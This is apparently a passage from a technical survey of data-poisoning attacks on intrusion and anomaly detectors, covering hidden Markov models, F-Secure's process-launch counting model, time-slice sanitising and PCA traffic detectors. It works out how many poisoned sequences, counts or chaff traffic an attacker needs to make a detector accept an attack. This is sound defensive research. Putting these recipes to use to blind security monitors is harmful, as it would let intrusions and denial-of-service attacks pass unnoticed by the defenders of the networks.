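The effect is easiest to calculate when each state emits only one symbol. The states are then visible, the expected counts become ordinary counts, and the clean counts don't change during training. The figures below are calculated from the update formula, not measured.

Suppose the training data for a program holds 100,000 system calls. Another call follows "read" 1,000 times, but it is never "execute", which starts another program. The estimated probability of going from read to execute is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. To avoid this, the detector replaces zeros with a floor of 0.000001, whose natural logarithm is −13.8.

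An attacker now inserts sequences of 20 calls, each of which goes from read to execute once and contains no other departure from read. After k copies the probability is k/(1,000 + k):

| Copies inserted | Probability of execute after read | Logarithm | Gain per symbol for a 20-call attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 (floor) | −13.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0010 | −6.9 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | −4.6 | 0.46 |
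| 111 | 0.10 | −2.3 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | −0.7 | 0.66 |

The last column shows how much the score improves for an attack that uses the transition once. Ten copies raise the logarithm by 9.2, and 6.9 of that comes from the first copy. To reach a probability of 0.1, the attacker has to insert about 111 copies, and the additional hundred or so add only 2.3. As long as k is small compared with 1,000, each doubling of the number of copies adds about 0.69. The attacker's returns therefore diminish rapidly, whereas an attacker who moves a centroid in a sliding window gains the same amount from each point.

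Ten copies of the inserted sequence contain 200 calls, or 0.2% of the training data, but they supply 1% of the transitions from read. If the normal data had only 100 transitions from read, the same ten copies would make the learned probability of execute after read 0.09. With 100,000 normal transitions, that probability would be only 0.0001.

The large jump from the first copy also depends on the floor. A common alternative is to add one imaginary observation of every possible transition before training. With 40 possible calls, the probability of execute then starts at 1/1,040, or about 0.001, and ten copies raise it to 11/1,050, or about 0.010. Its logarithm rises by 2.4 instead of 9.2. Poisoning changes this detector less only because it already gave the transition a higher probability before the copies were added.

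### Where the threshold lies

Whether a gain of 0.46 per symbol is enough depends on how far below the threshold the attack started. Suppose normal sequences score −1.2 per symbol on average. The attack has 20 factors in its probability, one for the first call and 19 for the transitions. Let 19 of the 20 have an average logarithm of −1.5, so that they are slightly less likely than usual, and let the remaining one be the move from read to execute. Without poison the attack scores −2.12. If the poison changes only that one transition, the attacker needs this many copies:

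| Threshold per symbol | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| −2.0 | 1 |
| −1.7 | 5 |
| −1.6 | 32 |
| −1.5 | 288 |
| −1.4 | no number is enough |

The last case is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even if execute always followed read, the other 19 factors would keep the attack's score at −1.43. An attacker could raise the score further by inserting copies of the entire attack, which would also make the other transitions more probable. A small difference in threshold can therefore determine whether one inserted sequence defeats the detector or hundreds barely affect it, so an experiment that reports a single threshold may show either result.

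An attack with several unfamiliar transitions starts with a much lower probability, but the same poison can make all of those transitions more probable. If an attack has five such transitions, each out of a state with 1,000 normal departures, ten inserted copies raise the attack's log-probability by 46, or 2.3 per symbol.

The rule that Warrender's group used tests each transition separately, so the numbers are simpler. The group tried thresholds between 0.01 and 0.0000001. The attacker in the example would need 11 copies at a threshold of 0.01, two at 0.001 and one at 0.0001. At 0.0000001, the detector would accept the transition without any poison, because the floor is higher than the threshold.

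The choice of rule matters more when the detector trains only on sequences it has accepted. A detector that averages over a sequence will accept an unfamiliar transition if enough normal calls surround it. At a threshold of −1.7, one move from read to execute passes in a sequence of 26 calls whose other factors have the usual average of −1.2. At a threshold of −1.4, the sequence needs 64 calls. Once the first of these sequences enters the training set, the transition becomes much more probable, so shorter sequences will pass.

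Padding doesn't help against a rule that tests every transition. As long as the threshold is above the floor, the detector rejects every sequence in which execute follows read, so the count stays at zero. The attacker also can't approach the target gradually, as with a centroid, because no transition lies halfway between this one and a familiar one. The same rule also stops the detector from learning legitimate new transitions unless someone adds them by hand.

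### When the states are really hidden

In a real HMM, a state can emit many symbols and training decides what each state stands for. The number of states then affects how much damage the poison does. Imagine ten inserted copies of a sequence that includes ten system calls in a row that never occur in normal data. What the model learns about these ten calls depends on whether it has states to spare:

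| States available for the poison | Log-probability of the ten calls |
|---|---|
| Ten spare states, one for each call | −4.6 |
| One spare state for all ten calls | −29 |
| None; the calls share a state with 10,000 normal calls | −69 |

With ten spare states, training can memorise the sequence. Only the poison visits these states, so its weight wᵢ in them is 1, and every emission and transition inside the sequence gets a probability of 1. Only the transition into the sequence has a lower probability, because ten poisoned transitions compete with 1,000 normal ones. The average score over the ten calls is −0.46, so the detector rates this part of the attack as more normal than normal traffic. A single copy of the sequence would give −0.69, which is almost as good for the attacker.

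With only one spare state, that state has to cover all ten calls. It emits each with probability 0.1 and transitions to itself with probability 0.9, and the sequence's negative log probability rises to 29. Without any spare state, each attack call makes up only 10 of a shared state's roughly 10,100 emissions, so the log probability is −6.9 per call before counting the transitions.

When attack calls share a state with normal calls, the model does not learn the order of the attack calls, so it also assigns them slightly higher probability in other orders and other places. A model with too few states therefore learns a whole family of attacks, but much less well than a model with spare states learns a single attack. Heavy poisoning of a shared state also makes its normal symbols less probable, which can cause false alarms.

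Training searches for the probabilities that best fit all the data, so it may use a spare state for normal sequences rather than for the poison. In the example, using one state for the poison improves the total fit by about 40 for each copy, or 400 for all ten. If the same state could improve the fit of 100,000 normal calls by more than 0.004 each, the best model would use it for them instead.

The traces of lpr, a printing program, that Warrender and colleagues studied differed mainly in how many times a frequent read-write pattern repeated, which depended on the length of the document. HMMs with random starting values used most of their states to describe this variation and became less likely to recognise the intrusion. Accuracy improved when the researchers set up a read state and a write state in a loop beforehand, which freed the other states for the rest of the program. The result shows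 that too few useful states can weaken a detector even on clean data like this, so cutting the number of states is a risky defence against memorised poison.

Operators who choose the number of hidden states automatically may add states that fit the poison without noticing. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) tested a related model, a spam filter based on word frequencies, by adding attack emails made of words typical of legitimate mail. It compared a model with one set of word frequencies to a model with two, using a criterion that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. The model with two sets scored better whenever there was any poison. The ordinary filter's accuracy fell rapidly under strong attacks, but the accuracy of the version with two sets stayed at around 0.9.

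The extra component defended that filter by separating the poison from the genuine spam. An HMM detector, however, treats everything in its training data as normal, including whatever an extra state has learned. The state would help the defender only if someone noticed that very few training sequences visited it, then examined those sequences.

### Different starts lead to different models

Baum-Welch training improves the fit in every round until it reaches a point where no small change helps. This may be only a local optimum, and a different random start can lead to a different one. Ariu and Giacinto used this to build varied detectors from the same data. They trained five HMMs on the same web traffic from Georgia Tech and measured detection at false-alarm rates up to 10%, on a scale where a perfect detector scores 1:

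| Attacks | HMM 1 | HMM 2 | HMM 3 | HMM 4 | HMM 5 | All five combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic web attacks | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Cross-site scripting and SQL injection | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The third model was the second best against generic attacks and the worst against the others, which insert hostile code into web pages or database queries. These differences arose without deliberate poisoning. If an experimenter trains one HMM on clean data and one on poisoned data, a difference of 0.1 between them could therefore be due to the random start. To attribute it to the poison, they need several starts for each dataset, or the same start for both.

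Poison can also change which optimum the training reaches. In the counting example, ten inserted sequences change the probabilities by a calculable amount, and removing them restores the old values exactly. With hidden states, a few poisoned sequences in an early round may lead the model to assign different roles to its states, which may also change the probabilities of unrelated sequences. The update formula still holds in every round, but the clean counts Cᵢⱼ in it are no longer fixed.

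The combined detector in the table takes the lowest of the five probabilities, so it raises an alarm if any one model assigns a request a low enough probability. Poison would have to raise an attack's probability in all five models to hide it. This might protect against poison that occupies a spare state in some models but not in others. Ariu and Giacinto did not test this, and a large amount of poison would probably affect all five models because they train on the same data.

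### Thresholds set from poisoned data

If the operator also uses the training data to set the threshold, the poison can lower the threshold while raising the attack's score. The most extreme rule sets the threshold at the lowest score in the training set. If that set includes an exact copy of the target, the threshold can't be higher than the target's score, so the detector will accept the target regardless of what the model has learned.

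Setting the threshold so that a fixed percentage of training sequences falls below it is safer, but only while inserted sequences make up no more than that percentage. Suppose there are 1,000 clean sequences and the operator sets the threshold so that 1%, or ten, fall below it. If an attacker inserts ten sequences with very low scores, they replace the clean sequences below the threshold, which drops to about the lowest clean score. If the attacker inserts 20, half of them score above the threshold, and the detector accepts attacks with similar scores.

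These two effects partly offset each other. As the model adapts to the poison, the poison's scores rise, so the poison lowers the threshold less. The operator can prevent the poison from lowering the threshold by setting it on separate data from a source the attacker could not reach. Warrender and colleagues already kept a second set of normal traces to decide when to stop training, but a second set from the same poisoned log would contain the same kind of poison.

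### Altering sequences instead of inserting them

An attacker with write access can change stored sequences. Replacing one call in the middle of a sequence removes two normal transitions from the counts, the one into that call and the one out of it, and adds two others.

Changing existing calls is only slightly better than inserting new sequences for hiding an attack. If the attacker changes the call after read to execute in ten of the 1,000 cases, the probability that execute follows read becomes 10/1,000, or 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 after ten insertions.

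Altering existing calls is far more effective at causing false alarms than inserting sequences. Suppose a legitimate transition occurs five times in 1,000 departures. Changing five calls removes it from the data, and its log probability falls from −5.3 to the floor of −13.8. Inserted sequences can only dilute the transition, so the attacker would have to bring the total to five million departures to reduce its probability from 0.005 to 0.000001.

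### Theory of learning from corrupted sequences

Security researchers have paid little attention to how poison changes an HMM's training. Caballero, Camacho and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data*, describe HMMs as an understudied target of attacks on machine learning. They work out how an attacker should alter the observations fed to an already trained HMM to mislead conclusions about its hidden states, but they explicitly leave out the estimation of the model's probabilities. Most of the relevant theory comes from statistics, where the usual aim is to estimate a model accurately despite some bad data.

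For visible states, Leskelä and Dreveton (2025), in *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths*, analyse the ordinary counting estimate when some of the sequences are completely arbitrary. They measure the error for each state by adding up the absolute differences between the estimated and true transition probabilities, and take the worst state. Their upper limit on this error includes a term for the corrupted sequences:

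4 × (share of corrupted sequences) / (frequency of the rarest state)

The division by the rarest state's frequency reflects the same weakness as the weight wᵢ. For example, a system call might make up 1% of normal data and never follow itself. If 1% of the training sequences contain only that call, they supply about half of all transitions from it, and the model learns that the call follows itself about half the time.

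Leskelä and Dreveton don't expect their constants to be the best possible. The error cannot exceed 2, so for a state with a frequency of 1%, the bound is informative only if fewer than 0.5% of the sequences are corrupt. At exactly 0.5%, the sequences of repeated calls would cause an error of about 0.67.

Even a small error in this sense can be serious for an anomaly detector. In the counting example, ten copies change the probabilities after read by a total of only about 0.02, but the log-likelihood score changes by 9.2. The score depends on the ratio between the old and new probabilities, and the probability of execute has grown almost ten thousandfold. Poisoning can therefore make a rare transition much more probable even when all the transition probabilities are guaranteed to be roughly right.

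Lecestre (2023), in *Robust estimation for ergodic Markovian processes*, proposes an estimator for HMMs with truly hidden states, and reports that no earlier estimator handled contamination for general HMMs with finitely many states. Ordinary training maximises the log-likelihood, which penalises a model without limit as the probability it gives a training sequence approaches zero. A few strange sequences can therefore force the model to give them more probability. Lecestre's method compares candidate models using a function that stays between −1 and 1, which limits each observation's influence on the choice.

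He proves that a moderate amount of contamination does not significantly worsen the estimate. The work is purely theoretical, and the constants are large. In his general theorem, the contamination term has a factor of 602, while the squared error it bounds can never exceed 1. If the bad observations are as different from the good ones as possible, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing once more than about one in 600 observations are bad.

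Like the bound for visible states, Lecestre's guarantee concerns the overall distribution of short runs of symbols, so it may hold even if the model has learned one rare attack. No estimator could rule this out from the counts alone, because ten copies of a poisoned sequence look the same as ten examples of a rare but legitimate task. A model flexible enough to learn the task can also learn the poisoned sequence.

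*Robustifying Algorithms of Learning Latent Trees with Vector Variables* (2021) uses simulations to test robust algorithms that infer how the hidden variables of an HMM connect to one another. In one test, the experimenters replaced some of the data with samples from another HMM that had the same structure but different probabilities, which is close to inserting plausible but false sequences. The robust algorithms reconstructed the structure with smaller errors than the ordinary versions. The tests measured neither the learned probabilities nor the detection of attacks.

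More recent work covers linear dynamical systems, which are similar to HMMs except that the state is a set of continuous quantities, such as temperatures or water levels, instead of one item from a list. *RobustLDS* (2026) examines estimators based on least-trimmed squares, a method that fits a model to the observations with the smallest errors and ignores the rest. Its experiments include bursts of consecutive bad data, reversed signs, and "high-leverage" points, whose extreme positions give them an unusually strong influence on the fit. Trimming works best against data that fits the model badly, so a poisoner who knows about it can choose sequences that fit well enough to be kept.

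## Tests of poisoned sequence and frequency models

Few experiments have measured how poisoning affects hidden Markov models (HMMs) used as anomaly detectors. In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues wrote that corrupted training data had received much less direct study than evasion in industrial systems, and the poisoning experiments they listed mostly concerned neural networks, principal component analysis and support vector machines. One detailed test of HMMs exists, from 2016. There is better evidence on simpler models that only count events, mainly because the security company F-Secure attacked one of its own models.

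### An optimised attack on HMM detectors

BAE Systems' *Thutmose* (2016), a report for the US Air Force, counts how many poisoned points an attacker must insert before a detector accepts a chosen target. The attacker has full knowledge of the detector and its training data. Each inserted point has to look normal to the current model, and the detector retrains after every insertion. BAE Systems built this procedure for bare algorithms and for complete intrusion detectors, including HMMPayl, the web-request detector that combines several HMMs with different random starts. Most of the network experiments used DARPA'99, simulated traffic from 1999. BAE Systems conceded that the data was outdated but argued that the test only needed ordinary traffic and an attack that the detector initially flagged.

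The attacker builds each poisoned sequence for an HMM symbol by symbol, choosing symbols that are common in the target and rare in the training data. If the current model flags the sequence, the attacker replaces symbols one at a time with the most common training symbol until the sequence passes. BAE Systems also tried general-purpose search methods, such as genetic algorithms, which need no knowledge of the model. These methods required retraining the HMM to evaluate every candidate, which took far too long on large datasets.

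This recipe ignores the order of the symbols, although order is the main reason for using an HMM. A variant that inserted the target's least familiar short runs did considerably worse. One likely explanation is that many web attacks contain bytes that normal requests never use. The model then gives these bytes a probability near zero wherever they occur, so the attacker gains most by raising the probability of the bytes themselves.

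BAE Systems compared algorithms on a much simpler task. The detectors learned normal colours, whose red, green and blue values each had a mean of 127 and a standard deviation of 30. The attacker wanted the detectors to accept a green-yellow and a goldenrod. Both targets contain the value 255, which is more than four standard deviations above the mean and so hardly ever occurs in normal data.

The number of poisoned points needed grew in proportion to the size of the training set. In a separate test, the change in the target's probability after a single insertion was almost exactly inversely proportional to that size. Both results fit the counting formula for HMMs, under which an attacker needs twice as many copies when there is twice as much normal data. Targets that initially looked more anomalous also took more effort, for both the HMM and the centroid detector.

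The counts differed so much between algorithms that BAE Systems plotted them on a logarithmic scale. A one-class support vector machine was much easier to poison than a centroid detector. However, the attack was different for each algorithm. The one against the centroid detector is provably the best possible, while those against the HMM and the support vector machine rely on rules of thumb. A high count for an HMM may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model.

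The search methods first looked for points that raised the target's score, but the threshold often rose almost as fast, so the detector still flagged the target. BAE Systems then changed the search's goal to closing the gap between score and threshold. Unexpectedly, the search often did this mainly by lowering the threshold, and the target's score changed little.

### Malware classification and altered inputs

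In *A Study On Effects Of Data Poisoning On HMMs*, a master's project at San José State University, Gonsalves (2018) poisoned HMMs used to classify malware. According to the abstract, the models still classified most files correctly as the percentage of poison rose, and Gonsalves concluded that HMMs work at both low and high levels of poisoning.

This is weak evidence that an HMM anomaly detector would resist poisoning. Accuracy is an average over many files, but an attacker who wants to hide one attack needs only one error. Adding ten copies of a sequence to the training data can make an HMM score that sequence as normal and leave its scores for nearly everything else unchanged. A malware classifier can also set its threshold using labelled malicious and harmless files, which an anomaly detector doesn't have. Finally, the percentage of training data that is poisoned doesn't show how well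 the attacker chose the poison.

Caballero and colleagues designed attacks against already trained HMMs to distort conclusions about the current hidden state, an earlier state or the most likely path through the hidden states. One case study attacks a model that labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech. These attacks don't change the learned probabilities, so the model handles the next unaltered sequence as well as before. By contrast, poisoned training data affects every later sequence until someone retrains the model on clean data.

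### Attacks already in the training log

Tests of HMM detectors on real traffic also involve an assumption that the traffic is free of poison. Ariu and Giacinto tested HMMPayl on requests to two university department websites, one at Georgia Tech and one at Cagliari. The Georgia Tech data held about 1.7 million packets from seven days. Nobody had labelled either dataset, and they treated both as free of known attacks because no one had reported any during the recording. One of their four sets of test attacks came from earlier work on HMM-Web (2009), a related detector that also combines several HMMs.

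Each day's data served in turn as the training set, and the other days' data as the test set. An unnoticed attack could therefore distort the results. If it occurred on the training day, the detector would learn to treat it as normal, and if it occurred on a test day, a correct alarm would count as a false one.

HMMPayl was best at detecting shell code, which is machine code that an attacker smuggles into a request. It averaged 0.988 on the Georgia Tech traffic and 0.996 on the Cagliari traffic, where a perfect detector scores 1. Ariu and Giacinto explain that shell code contains unprintable bytes, while normal requests consist mainly of printable text, so the model assigns these bytes a probability of around zero. Detection this accurate depends on the training data containing no such bytes. A single unnoticed shell-code attack in that data would raise their probability by an amount that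 depends on the volume of normal traffic and on how the model handles bytes that were not in its training data. Ariu and Giacinto did not add attacks to the training data to measure this.

### Counting which programs start which

F-Secure's Process Launch Distribution model (PLD), which has no hidden states, counts how often one program starts another and pools the counts from many computers. For example, Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and many programs start the Windows command prompt, but Word very rarely starts the command prompt. When it does, the cause may well be a malicious document sent by email.

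The score compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance. Leaving out some small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

score = J × T / (P × C)

where J is the number of times the parent program started this child, P is the number of times the parent started anything, C is the number of times anything started the child, and T is the total number of launches. A pair that occurs as often as chance predicts scores 1. Low scores are suspicious. A rare program does not score low merely for being rare, which avoids alarms about every new software installer.

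Percentiles of the scores divide all launches into anomaly categories. Category 1 holds the 90% of launches with the highest scores, category 2 the next 9%, category 3 the next 0.9%, and so on. (F-Secure's first article on the attacks labels the same steps 1, 10, 20 and so on, while its later report numbers them consecutively.)

*How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) describes attacks on a PLD model trained by 247 computers as part of SHERPA, an EU project on the ethics and security of AI. In 24 hours the computers reported 22,478,835 launches of 41,975 distinct pairs. The average was 91,007 launches per computer, but one computer reported 5.6 million, a quarter of the total. The attacker controlled one computer, knew the previous day's pooled model and could report any counts. Unlike an attacker poisoning a web server, this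 one did not have to get each event past the detector.

### Three ways to poison the counts

In the simplest attack, the attacker reports extra launches of the target pair. Suppose that, apart from the target pair, the parent has started programs 50,000 times, other programs have started the child 40,000 times, and there have been 22.5 million launches in total. About 89 launches of the pair would be expected by chance, so one launch scores 0.011 and 89 launches score 1. If the parent and the child each had a million launches, the attacker would need about 49,000 to reach a score of 1, so common programs are harder to use in an attack. In an HMM, by contrast, the probability of a transition depends on how often the first event occurs but not on how common the second one is elsewhere.

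Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on ten randomly chosen suspicious pairs. The attacker calculated the required count from the previous day's model, but the other computers' counts had changed by the next update. Using the exact count worked about half the time, and using a count 20% higher always worked. When the parent or the child had only tens of thousands of launches, a few hundred or a few thousand extra launches were enough, a small number compared with the 91,007 that an average computer reported.

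Another attack reports negative counts to make the parent and the child look rarer. It reached category 1 in 70% of cases and category 3 in 80%. It sometimes overshot, which made the score negative and put the pair in the most suspicious category. The number of launches can't be negative, so a simple check that rejects negative counts stops this attack completely.

The remaining attack lowers the thresholds. The attacker injects many unrelated pairs of common programs that rarely start each other, keeping each count low enough that the pair still scores below the target. These pairs fill the lowest percentiles, so the target moves to a less suspicious category although its own count has not changed. Kirichenko's group tried it on two pairs that had each occurred once:

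| Target | Pairs injected | Launches injected | Share of the day's launches | Category before | Category after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fshoster32.exe starts chrome.exe | 616 | 9,047 | 0.04% | 6 | 4 |
| OfficeClickToRun.exe starts rundll32.exe | 3,258 | 345,466 | 1.5% | 5 | 2 |

Because the categories are based on percentiles, the target needs about 1% of all launches below it to get into category 2, or roughly 220,000, and 10% to get into category 1, or 2.2 million. The smaller attack changed the scores so little that it could pass for normal day-to-day variation. The larger attack used almost four times as many launches as an average computer reports and raised the density of very low scores thirtyfold, so monitoring the thresholds would reveal it. However, even the larger number of launches would not stand out on the machine that reported 5.6 million.

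### Defences that change how reports are combined

Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, tested defences on a larger network, with 3,149 computers reporting on the day of the attack. Some replace the sum of the counts with a calculation that extreme values should affect less. The median uses the middle count. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest counts from the computers that report a given pair. Marchal's group also combined 10% trimming with weight normalisation, which rescales every computer's report so that all have equal influence.

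One attacker then tried to move five pairs into category 1 by reporting extra launches. Without the attack, the plain sum put one pair in category 7 and the others in category 6. With it, they ended up in these categories:

| Pair | Honest computers reporting it | Plain sum | Median | Trim 10% | Trim 30% | Trim 50% | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmd.exe, cabarc.exe | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
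| services.exe, check_mk_agent.exe | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| KAPS.exe, conhost.exe | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Teams.exe, OUTLOOK.EXE | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| ngentask.exe, WerFault.exe | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Rounding explains the results for the trimmed mean. Between two and six computers, including the attacker, report each pair. Trimming 10% removes nothing, because 10% of six reports is less than one. Trimming 30% removes at least one report from the three pairs with four or more, and the defence works for those three. The other two pairs have only two or three reports, so 30% trimming also removes nothing and the attacker's count remains.

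Even 50% trimming therefore fails once the attacker's computers outnumber the honest ones reporting the pair. For these five pairs, that takes between two and six computers out of more than 3,000. Marchal and colleagues conclude that an attack spread over a few computers completely defeats essentially any robust way of combining the reports in such a setting. By definition, hardly any computers report a suspicious pair, so most honest computers contribute no counts to offset the attacker's.

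These methods also damage the model when nobody is attacking it. They work best if all computers produce similar data, but a programmer's machine may launch thousands of short-lived processes that an office computer never runs. Trimming discards those legitimate counts. It can also help the attacker, because lower counts for the parent and the child mean that the target pair needs fewer launches. With 10% trimming, all five attacks needed less poison than against the plain sum. For the first pair in the table, the number of launches needed fell from 2.7 million to about 216,000.

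### Detecting poisoned reports

The alternative is to keep the sum but discard suspicious reports before adding them up. Marchal's group built a second anomaly detector to do this. It describes each computer's report with 18 numbers, two for each of categories 2 to 10. One is the share of the computer's launches that fall into the category, and the other is the share that belongs to the most frequent pair in it. The detector then identifies suspicious reports with an elliptic envelope, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to normal data and flags points far from its centre.

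Unpoisoned computers report very few launches in the suspicious categories, so launches added by an attacker stand out. In one example, the attacker added 1,630 launches of a category 6 pair. The most frequent pair in that category typically made up about 0.001% of launches on unpoisoned computers, but between 1% and 10% on poisoned ones.

As Patel (2021) explains in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, F-Secure had many honest reports but no examples of real poisoning, so the detector was trained only on honest ones. It caught all 1,000 poisoned reports in each of five tests, one for each target pair. AUROR, an earlier method that sorts reports into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious, caught between 87% and 100%. Because AUROR always flags a minority, it also tends to reject many honest reports when few or none are poisoned.

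In a preliminary test with the same setting, the elliptic envelope mistakenly rejected 14 of 500 honest reports, or 2.8%. At that rate, a network of 3,149 computers would lose about 88 honest reports a day. With a more lenient setting, the envelope rejected only three of the 500 and still caught all 4,500 poisoned reports.

The poison in these tests came from the attacks that the 18 numbers were designed to catch. The attacker did not try to evade the new detector, but doing so would be difficult. A computer that reports 90,000 launches a day could add only about one launch of the target pair and still look typical. To hide 1,630 such launches among ordinary ones, it would have to report about 163 million launches, roughly seven times as many as all 247 computers in the earlier study. An attacker could instead spread the launches across many computers, but would need nearly one computer per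 launch.

The second detector could itself be poisoned, because it learned from 18,291 reports collected over a week, and an attacker already present that week could have influenced what it classifies as normal. Its setting allowed it to ignore the most unusual 5% of those reports, about 915, which gives some protection.

### Voting among time slices

A single site can compare different periods of its own log when it has no other computers to compare itself with. Cretu and colleagues proposed this in 2008 as a way to clean unlabeled training data. Their method divides the log into time slices and trains a small model on each. Each model then classifies every item in the data as normal or abnormal. The system discards items that too many models classify as abnormal and trains the final detector on the rest.

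The method relies on attacks being brief. With 100 slices and a simple majority vote, an attack that occurs in only three slices gets up to 97 abnormal votes, because only the three models trained on it classify it as normal. If a single copy is enough to make a slice model accept the attack, a patient attacker can still avoid a majority by placing one in at least 50 slices. Legitimate tasks that run once a month may also get too many abnormal votes, and the final detector will then raise false alarms about them.

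An attacker does not need to spread out the copies if every slice model already accepts the poison. Kloft and Laskov expected this weakness in automatic sanitising, and HMMs that average over a sequence have it too. If the slice models use the same threshold and floor as the detector in the earlier padding example, they will all accept a move from "read" to "execute" when it is surrounded by enough ordinary calls, and the sequence will get no abnormal votes. About ten such sequences would then make the transition familiar to the final model, even if they all arrived in the same hour.

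## Principal component analysis: widening the range of normal network traffic

The traffic on different links of a large network tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns can describe most of it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these patterns, and a PCA detector flags traffic that doesn't fit them. It ignores even large changes in traffic if they follow one of these patterns. A poisoner can therefore hide an attack by making the training data vary more in the attack's direction.

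### What the components leave over

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed a PCA detector in 2004 for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. In 2009, a group from Berkeley and Intel published a way to poison it, along with a defence called Antidote. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes both in detail.

The group used data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes. A flow is the traffic that enters at one node and leaves at another or at the same one, so Abilene had 144 flows. The detector's input is the total traffic on each of 54 links, measured every five minutes, rather than the individual flows. If an attacker sends δ extra units along flow q, the vector of link measurements x changes by δR, where R has a 1 for every link on the flow's route and a 0 for every other link.

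Training works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean c from every measurement.
2. Find the direction along which the data varies most. This is the first principal component.
3. Among the directions at right angles to those already found, take the one with the most variation, and repeat until there are K components.

For Abilene, four components capture most of the variation. With the components as the columns of a matrix V, the detector's score is the squared length of the part they can't explain, called the residual:

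score = ‖(I − VVᵀ)(x − c)‖²

The threshold comes from a formula, the Q-statistic, that assumes bell-shaped residuals.

The detector responds only to the part of R that is orthogonal to the components. Nelson measures the size of that part with the residual rate, ‖(I − VVᵀ)R‖, the increase in the residual for each unit of attack traffic. For a flow that crosses four links, R has length 2, so the rate lies between 0 and 2. On clean data, 99% of the flows had a median rate above 1. The two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles had consistently low rates, so attacks along them could go undetected without any poisoning.

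### A two-dimensional example

Suppose there are two measurements, x and y, both centred on zero. Normal data has a variance of 4 along x and 1 along y, and the two are uncorrelated. A detector that keeps one component uses the x direction, so the residual is the distance from zero along y. If the threshold is three standard deviations of the residual, the detector flags any point with y above 3 or below −3. An attack at x = 0, y = 8 has a residual of 8.

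Now let a share ν of the training data be poison at x = 0, half of it at y = m and half at y = −m. The two variances become

along x: 4(1 − ν)

along y: (1 − ν) + νm²

With ν = 10%, the variance along x is 3.6. When m is greater than √27, or about 5.2, the variance along y is larger, and the component switches from x to y. The attack's residual then falls from 8 to 0, and it would be 0 for an attack of any size along y.

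| Attacker's share | Distance m at which the component switches |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17.2 |
| 5% | 7.5 |
| 10% | 5.2 |
| 25% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.7 |

When poison makes up 10% of the data, it lies more than five standard deviations from normal data along y, and the clean detector would flag all of it. To get the poison past that detector in one batch, an attacker needs it to make up at least 25% of the data.

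A patient attacker needs less. Suppose the operator retrains every week on the points that the detector accepted that week, and resets the threshold to three standard deviations of the new residuals. The attacker supplies 10% of the data and always places it right at the current threshold:

| Week | Poison placed at | Variance along y | Variance along x | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 3.6 | 4.02 |
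| 2 | 4.02 | 2.52 | 3.6 | 4.76 |
| 3 | 4.76 | 3.17 | 3.6 | 5.34 |
| 4 | 5.34 | 3.75 | 3.6 | the component switches to y |

(The table does not account for the few normal points that the filter discards.) None of the poison raises an alarm. It changes only the threshold in the first three weeks, and in the fourth the principal component changes direction.

As with centroid detectors, the attack has a limit. When the attacker's share of the data, ν, is below one ninth, the variance along y levels off at (1 − ν)/(1 − 9ν), which exceeds 4(1 − ν) only if ν is greater than 1/12, or 8.3%. An attacker with 5% of the data can raise the threshold to at most about 3.9, well short of the 7.5 needed to turn the component.

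### Three attackers on a backbone network

In the Abilene experiments, the attacker wants to send a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm its victim, along one flow without the network operator noticing. The attacker controls a router or some customers' computers at the node where the flow enters. During training, the attacker sends junk traffic, or chaff, along the same flow, but cannot remove other people's traffic or falsify the measurements. Nelson compares three levels of knowledge:

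- The uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic and adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times.
- The locally informed attacker sees the traffic on the link where the flow enters the network. Whenever it exceeds its average, the attacker raises the excess to a chosen power and adds that much chaff.
- The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Nobody could do this in practice, but it gives an idea of how bad such poisoning could get.

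In Nelson's solution to a simplified version of the problem, a globally informed attacker puts all the chaff on the links that the target flow uses. The attacker does not poison the largest flows, even though these have the most influence on the components.

Chaff that follows existing traffic also has an advantage over random chaff, as the two-dimensional example illustrates. Suppose the attacker adds half a unit along y for every unit of x. The variance along y rises from 1 to 2, which is still half of that along x. Random chaff with the same variance would leave the component unchanged, but this chaff is correlated with x and turns the component by 32 degrees. Traffic on the entry link probably follows much the same daily cycle as the rest of the network, so the locally informed attacker would get some of this benefit without seeing any other link.

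The data covered 24 weeks in 2004. Nelson trained the detector on one week in August and tested it on the next, a pair chosen because PCA missed the fewest attacks on it. The test simulated an attack on each of the 144 flows in each of the week's 2,016 five-minute intervals. Each flow was the target in turn, and the results are averages over all of them:

| Extra traffic on the target flow's links | Attacker | False-negative rate |
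|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.67% |
| 10% | Locally informed | 28% |
| 10% | Globally informed | 38% |
| 30% | Globally informed | about 90% |

The uninformed attacker did worst. Other accounts of the work give slightly different figures. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports a rise from 4% to 24% with 10% extra traffic, and a doubling with only 4% extra traffic. *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* (Rubinstein) describes the increase as sevenfold.

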